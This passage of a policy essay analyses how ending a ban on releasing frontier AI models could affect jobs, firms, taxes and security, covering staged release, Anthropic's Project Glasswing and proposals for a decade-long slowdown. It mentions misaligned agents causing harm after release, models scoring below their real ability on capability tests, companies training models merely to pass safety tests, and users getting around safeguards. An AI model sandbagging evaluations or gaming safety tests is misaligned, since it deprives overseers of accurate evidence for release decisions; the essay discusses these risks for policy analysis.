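When the queue is short, people finish in about nine and a half months on average. As it grows, each person waits longer, because the number who finish in a year can never exceed Z. Levy Yeyati sets Z at 2.6% of the workforce, just enough to match the job losses at the peak of the slower path. At the peak of the faster path, 8.75% of the workforce would lose their jobs in a year.

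As the wait gets longer, more people retire or claim disability benefits and never come back. On the slower path, 8% of displaced workers leave the labour force for good, compared with 26% on the faster path, although AI eventually replaces the same amount of work on both. Levy Yeyati set up the model using the 8% figure, which comes from a 2024 US survey of people who had lost their jobs. The 26% is a result of the model, and nobody has observed anything like it. If the system could handle only half as many people, the figures would be 24% and 45%.

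Faster adoption also brings the benefits sooner. Levy Yeyati calculates that the faster path would be worth its cost in lost output if AI eventually raised productivity by at least 12%, or by at least 7.2% if the free time of people who stop working counts as a benefit. He compares these thresholds with estimates based on work by the OECD, which range from about 4% to 9%. At the top of that range, the faster path would leave people better off only if their free time counts, and at the bottom it would not leave them better off even then.

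Each person who loses a job lengthens the wait for everyone else looking for work. At the peak of the slower path, one more displaced worker costs the others the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings. Five years later, that cost would be 0.46 years. The employer who replaces the worker pays none of it and so has too little reason to wait. If a ban ended suddenly, many employers could face this choice in the same month.

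Even the faster path would take far longer than a single quarter. Levy Yeyati treats instant adoption only as a theoretical limit and gives no results for it, but by simple arithmetic, all the remaining job losses, equal to 31.5% of the workforce, would come at once, and the retraining system would need at least 12 years to handle them. Governments would surely expand retraining long before then. How fast they could do so is an open question, since nobody has measured even the present capacity.

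### Skills, firms, taxes and credit

People who do find new jobs often earn less. In Levy Yeyati's survey data, displaced workers aged 55 to 67 who had found work were typically earning about 26% less than before, compared with 5% less for those under 35. These pay cuts were measured in a period when job losses were spread out over time. If thousands of accountants or programmers were looking for work in the same month, their skills would probably lose more of their value.

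Korinek and colleagues show that the harm to workers can take the form of lower wages, unemployment or both, depending on how quickly wages adjust. In the most extreme of their three scenarios, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. If employers are fairly slow to cut wages, pay in management, professional, sales and office jobs is 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, and unemployment among these workers reaches 17.9%. If wages adjust immediately, unemployment in this group is only 2.6%, but pay is 42% lower. People in other occupations, such as electricians, earn much more than they would have without AI. The researchers attach no probability to this scenario, and they also consider a modest one in which unemployment barely changes.

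Whole companies could lose their value faster than individual skills do. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) offers a theory of when AI displaces people gradually and when it does so suddenly. Displacement is gradual when firms combine people and machines and slowly change the mix. It can be sudden when some firms already use only people and others only machines, because a small improvement in AI can then make the machine-only firms cheap enough to drive the human-only firms out of business. Even without a ban, unemployment might rise slowly at first and then spike. A ban on release could make such a spike more likely, because the new models might be well past the tipping point when they arrived.

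Lenders would lose money if companies declined too quickly to repay their debts. Suppose a software company is worth $10 billion and owes $4 billion. If new models cut its value to $3 billion within weeks, its lenders stand to lose about $1 billion. If the decline took three years, the company could use its profits to pay down the debt first. Banks would have similar trouble with mortgages if many office workers lost their jobs in the same quarter. Investors would see some of this coming, so share prices would probably start to fall when the end of the ban became likely, as technology shares did after the November elections.

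Economists have not worked out how large these losses would be. Korinek and colleagues deliberately leave out financial disruption and the cycle in which people who lose their jobs spend less, causing further job losses. Both would matter much more in a sudden shock than in a gradual one, so a similar amount of automation in a single quarter could cause more unemployment than their model suggests.

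Governments would need money just as one of their main sources of revenue shrank. In the worked example with limited hiring, if the people who lost their jobs had earned average pay, total wages would be almost 6% lower at the peak, and payroll taxes would fall by roughly the same percentage. The longer-term problem is that wages might not grow with the economy. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the economy is 32% larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI, but workers as a group earn almost exactly the same. Nearly all the gain goes to the owners of capital, whose income is 81% higher.

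There would be enough money to compensate people who lost income. The paper estimates that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore the income of workers in cognitive occupations and still leave everyone else far better off. But a government that relied on payroll taxes could not collect that much. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which sets out the company's plans for responding to job losses, says that unprecedented unemployment would require new sources of tax revenue. Congress would find it hard to create them within three months.

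### Whether companies would adopt the models that fast

Everything so far assumes that employers will use the new models as soon as they can buy them. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think predictions of sudden disruption are wrong to assume this. *Lab vs. Life*, a discussion of their work, reports that they expect AI's largest economic effects to take decades.

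Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, separates three stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people and organisations slowly learn to use them and change how they work. A ban on release delays the second and third stages, and ending it removes only the legal obstacle. A hospital that buys a better model still has to connect it to patient records, check its mistakes, train staff and decide who is responsible when it is wrong. Narayanan also stresses the gap between a model and a useful product, because a high test score doesn't show that anyone can rely on the model at work. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, he and Kapoor warn readers not to change their view of AI's whole future because of one release.

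Some people at the companies partly agree. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told NPR (*A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy*, 2026) that he expects AI to keep improving very fast but to spread through the economy more slowly than people think. Some benefits would also come slowly. Amodei points out that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he fears that a flood of AI-designed drugs would overwhelm it.

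The evidence on adoption so far gives Narayanan and Kapoor a good deal of support. In a late 2025 Census Bureau survey, which Korinek and colleagues use, 18% of US firms reported using AI. Those firms employed 32% of workers, but most of these firms used AI for only a few tasks. Korinek and colleagues therefore assume that in mid-2026 people were using AI for only about a tenth of the work it could already help with. The law was not holding adoption back, since capable models had been on sale for years by then.

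Korinek and colleagues report that AI has also had fairly muted effects on the labour market so far, even though people use it much more, and that the evidence on starting pay in the jobs most exposed to it is mixed. The one-quarter example above would be a drastic change, with more than three million people losing their jobs each month.

Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic and one of Korinek's co-authors, says the disruption has not shown up yet, according to Fortune (2026). He and Amodei disagree about what is coming, but both think early-career workers in jobs that AI can do are the most vulnerable at present. Korinek and colleagues warn that the lack of disruption so far could mean either that AI will have modest effects or that the economy is at the very beginning of a much larger change. In their model, the scenarios barely differ before 2027.

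History also suggests that adoption would be slow. Even so, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that earlier waves of automation caused significant hardship for displaced workers, although many workers later saw strong gains in real wages.

Companies might adopt AI faster after a ban than before it, because much of the slow work that Narayanan describes could go on while the ban was in force. If the law left existing models on sale, companies would spend those years connecting them to their records, writing rules for their use and training staff. A company that uses an AI model through a programming interface can often switch to a better one by changing a single setting. Factories had to rearrange their machines when they replaced steam with electricity, but a call centre that already used AI agents for simple complaints might give them the difficult ones within weeks. A ban that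 also removed existing models from the market would instead slow adoption, because companies would lose their practice and have to start again.

*Organizing Intelligence* suggests that even if old firms never adopt the new models, AI could still spread through new firms that are built around it and take the old firms' customers. This would take longer in trades that depend on reputation, licences or physical equipment than in work such as translation or simple programming.

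Levy Yeyati's model offers a rough check on the worked example. At the peak of his faster path, about 2.2% of the workforce would lose their jobs in a quarter. For 6% to lose their jobs in a quarter, adoption would have to be almost three times as fast as on that path and peak immediately. A shock that large across the whole economy is therefore unlikely in the first quarter after a ban. A sudden shock to a few occupations is much more plausible, especially where the work is already done through software. Job losses across the economy could still build up over the next two or three years faster than people could retrain.

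Slow adoption would protect safety much less than it would protect the economy. A criminal could use a new model to break into a hospital's computers while the hospital was still consulting its lawyers about relying on the model. Large numbers of misaligned agents could also cause harm before customers had reorganised their offices to use AI. The worst security problems after a sudden release could therefore arrive within days, long before most of the economic gains that were supposed to justify ending the ban.

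## How a ban could end gradually

After a sudden release, hospitals, software makers and workers would have little time to adjust. How much time they get depends on who ends the ban and how early companies can tell that it will end.

### Who ends the ban, and what companies do first

A fixed end date is the easiest and cheapest to prepare for. Suppose a company wants 100,000 chips ready for a training run on the day a ban ends. At $5 an hour per chip, renting them costs $360 million a month. If the company knows the date, it can rent the chips three months early for about $1.1 billion. If the ban instead has a 2% chance of ending in any month, the company would have to hold the chips for 50 months on average, at a cost of about $18 billion. A fixed date also means that every competitor prepares for the same day, which strengthens the temptation to cut tests short.

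Companies can usually see a vote coming too, though less precisely, and they can influence it. They would lobby first and spend more on preparation as support for repeal grew. Legislators can write a phased ending into the repeal, but they might end the ban all at once if a rival's success had alarmed them.

A court ruling is harder to predict, and the judges would decide whether the law was valid, not whether the models were safe. Companies that expected to win would keep models ready to release. Judges can make the change less sudden by delaying when their ruling takes effect. In 1982 the US Supreme Court struck down the powers of the new bankruptcy courts but gave Congress about three months to fix the law before the decision took effect.

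If a treaty collapses because one country defects, only the defector knows the date in advance, as the Soviet Union did when it broke the moratorium on nuclear testing in 1961. Other governments would probably lift their own bans in alarm, and nobody would have time to check the models.

A regulator can instead lift the ban for one company at a time, when it judges that company's evidence of safety sufficient. MIRI's conditions for ending its treaty also depend on expert judgment. Lifting the ban this way gives companies a reason to spend money on that evidence, and their models would pass the safety tests at different times. But a company might train its models just to pass the tests, and officials might delay indefinitely because people would blame them more for approving a dangerous model than for holding back a useful one.

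The US government lifted its June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in stages. It had imposed them over fears that users could bypass the models' guardrails. Two weeks later, the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" but kept Fable 5 restricted (Fortune, 2026). Within days, it lifted the remaining controls and Fable 5 became available again worldwide, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

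Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its cybersecurity safeguards and cooperate more with the government, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026). But Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that outsiders did not know which changes had satisfied the officials. Other companies therefore could not tell what evidence they would need. This mattered to OpenAI because the government had asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

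### Releasing models in steps

A government could use several methods together to spread out a release:

| Method | Who decides | On what evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ceiling on capability or compute that rises in steps | A technical agency, within limits set by law | Test scores or training records, and incidents since the last step | Models score below their real ability, or better methods outrun a compute limit |
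| Licences for one model or one use | A licensing agency | Tests of the model and its safeguards in that use | Users get around the safeguards, or applications pile up |
| A limit on the number of users | The agency, when the company applies for more | Faults and misuse among existing users | Customers resell access, or someone steals the model |
| A notice period for defenders | The agency, advised by security services | Flaws found and repaired, and how close rivals are | A rival releases first, or repairs take too long |
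| Support for displaced workers | Congress funds it and the Labor Department runs it | Layoffs, benefit claims and time out of work | The data or the money arrive too late |

Releasing everything under a rising ceiling could take a long time. In the earlier example of a three-year ban on release, companies end up with models 42 points ahead of the best public ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Suppose the agency then raises the ceiling by seven points every three months, twice the usual pace of progress. Companies keep improving their unreleased models by 14 points a year, so the gap shrinks by only 14 points a year and closes after three years. Companies would press for bigger steps throughout.

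The legal limit on compute might even have to fall. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as assumed earlier, an agency that wanted effective compute to grow only threefold a year would have to halve the limit every year.

If the agency announces the date of each step, companies will rush to meet every date. The agency could avoid this by publishing only the earliest possible date for each step and requiring good results from the previous one, but companies would then find it harder to plan.

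Licences for a single use are easiest to enforce when the company runs the model itself. A model licensed for drug discovery can usually write malicious code too, so enforcing the licence depends on classifiers that block other requests. Releasing the model's weights openly would make both this kind of licence and any limit on users unenforceable.

The number of users determines which faults the developer is likely to see. If a dangerous fault appears once in ten million conversations on average, and 10,000 people each hold ten conversations a day, there is about a 26% chance that it will appear within a month. With a million users, it would appear about 30 times on average in the same period. An agency could start with a small group to find common faults and expand it to find rarer ones. But trials with honest customers, like tests by a company's own engineers, may reveal little about how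 criminals would misuse the model.

Support for workers has to be ready before the layoffs begin. Since 1970 the United States has had a programme that automatically extends unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment passes a set level, so nobody has to prove that AI caused a particular layoff. But its main trigger uses a 13-week average, so it would react slowly if many people lost their jobs in one quarter. Benefits also don't create places in retraining courses, and in Levy Yeyati's model the number of places limits how fast people return to work. The agency could delay the next step while the queue for retraining was long, although an official responsible for computer security may know little about jobs.

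### Claude Mythos Preview and the defenders' head start

The best-documented case of giving defenders advance notice was voluntary. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic did not plan a general release. Instead, the company gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and repair flaws in their own and open-source software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

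The partners found flaws much faster than people could repair them. By May 22, they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found using an older Claude model on an earlier version.

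Repairs to open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, went much more slowly. Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 projects, and it flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real, including 1,094 that were serious. Maintainers had patched 75 of the estimated 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had told them about. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

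Anthropic expected to confirm about 3,900 serious open-source flaws among the model's existing findings. If maintainers had patched 75 since the April announcement, they would have needed to patch roughly ten times as fast to finish by mid-November. This comparison is a little unfair to the maintainers, because Anthropic probably missed some patches and expected many more soon.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier is more sceptical. He denies that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and complains that Anthropic withheld the details needed to check its data. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold some of these details, since publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers, but withholding them also made its results hard to verify.

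Independent tests support the claim that the model was unusually capable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had it attack simulated company networks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed one simulation in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in three. These tests did not measure how well it found flaws in ordinary software, which was Schneier's point. The networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them, so the results do not show that it could break into a well-protected bank.

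The head start over other leading companies was very short. Anthropic had expected it to last six to 18 months, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). About three weeks after the announcement, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the first simulation in two of ten attempts, while the version of Mythos Preview that AISI had tested by then had completed it in three. OpenAI put strict guardrails on the public version of GPT-5.5 and gave vetted defenders a less restricted one.

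On June 2, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools, but that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release. Yet Fable 5, a model of the same class, was already public by June 12, when the government had it withdrawn. Either Anthropic had improved its safeguards very quickly or it had accepted weaker ones than it had described.

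The head start over people using open-weight models lasted longer. GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model when it was released in June. In July, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, found that its cyber skills were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's model from February. In November, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulations. So by November at the latest, about seven months after the April announcement, anyone could download a model with abilities comparable to those of Mythos Preview.

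Restricting models like Mythos gave Mozilla and others months to repair real flaws, so Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* goes too far in arguing that such restrictions had become pointless because open-weight models were already so useful to attackers. But a regulator planning a notice period would need to base its length on how quickly foreign developers catch up, and to pay for repairs as well as access to the model. After a ban, the notice period would also have to bind every domestic company, because one early release would end the head start for everyone.

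### Bostrom on how long to wait

Seven months is a short delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks how long people should be willing to wait for superintelligence itself. He compares developing it to having risky surgery for a fatal disease, because about 170,000 people die every day and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure most of what kills them.

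His simplest model assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, death rates fall to those of a healthy 20-year-old and people can expect to live about 1,400 more years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Building it immediately gives people a longer life expectancy than never building it if the risk of it going badly is below about 97%, because (1 − risk) × 1,400 is then more than 40.

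Bostrom then supposes that safety research reduces the risk over time. Waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to:

(death rate now − death rate afterwards) ÷ (death rate now + rate at which research reduces the risk)

The death rates are 1/40 and 1/1,400 a year. If the risk starts at 20% and halves every year, people should wait about 2.6 years, until it is 3.4%. If it falls by 10% a year, they should wait about eight months. If it falls by 1% a year, they should not wait, because the added safety would not make up for the extra deaths.

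These answers depend heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the eight-month wait would become almost eleven years. Bostrom also counts only people alive now. Someone who cares about future generations would consider extinction a far greater loss and would usually wait longer. He leaves that view for later work and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

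In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that researchers learn fastest once they can study the finished system. Under that assumption, it is often better to build quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying widely. A ban on release would fit this advice better than a ban on training, provided companies worked on safety during the pause and did not use the system to build a stronger one.

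He also prefers a decision based on test results to a date chosen in advance. But tests may be weak evidence. In his model, a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe passes any one test 80% of the time, so a regulator that relied on a single test would usually approve it. Even a sensible pause might never end, because people can keep putting off the decision to end it.

### A ten-year slowdown

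Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project recommend a much longer delay. In their scenario *AI 2040*, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the US and Chinese governments postpone it to 2040. They call this "Plan A" and don't present it as a prediction. A co-author, Larsen, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Bostrom's basic formula gives a recommended wait of about that length if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

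Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a broadly sympathetic critique, explains how the slowdown would work. From about 2030, the two countries would stop improving AI software but let the supply of compute grow, so models would become more capable mostly by using more chips. Companies could still research new algorithms but would have to publish them, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. Relying on more chips would let developers run large models that reason in readable text, which are easier to check than smaller ones that reason in strings of numbers.

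The plan would also create a large overhang. Compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and the AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make runaway self-improvement about five times as fast. A process that would otherwise have taken a year would take about two weeks if the agreement collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. A country that broke the agreement could also start using all the forbidden algorithms at once.

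To prevent this, each country would put almost all its data centres where the other could destroy them, the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada. The chips would also need regular coded messages from the rival government to keep running. Forethought doubts that either government would carry out the threat to destroy the other's data centres. China would have to detect American cheating within days and then attack, knowing it would probably lose its own data centres too. Destroying the factories and robots that could replace the data centres would wreck most of both economies.

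Forethought suggests freezing the supply of chips and letting software improve slowly instead. Less unused capability would build up. Governments could also add chips later if software turned out to be the riskier route, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy chips they already had. But better software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and the resulting models might be harder to understand. Forethought leans towards starting this way but is not sure it is safer.

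Plan A assumes that superintelligence is near. Kokotajlo thinks it is probably only a few years away, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). The plan also requires the US and Chinese governments to fear losing control of AI more than they fear each other, and to keep doing so through several changes of leadership. A reader on the project's blog replied that politicians treat AI and China as separate issues, and that a government that believed in superintelligence would probably take over the AI companies. At their September summit, Trump and Xi did not agree to any limits on training.

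How much a collapse would matter depends on how dangerous AI would have been without a deal. Forethought notes that if extinction were already 99% likely, a faster race could hardly make things worse. But if the risk were 10% and a shortage of chips would have kept progress gradual, a failed Plan A could leave people in much more danger than if governments had never tried it.
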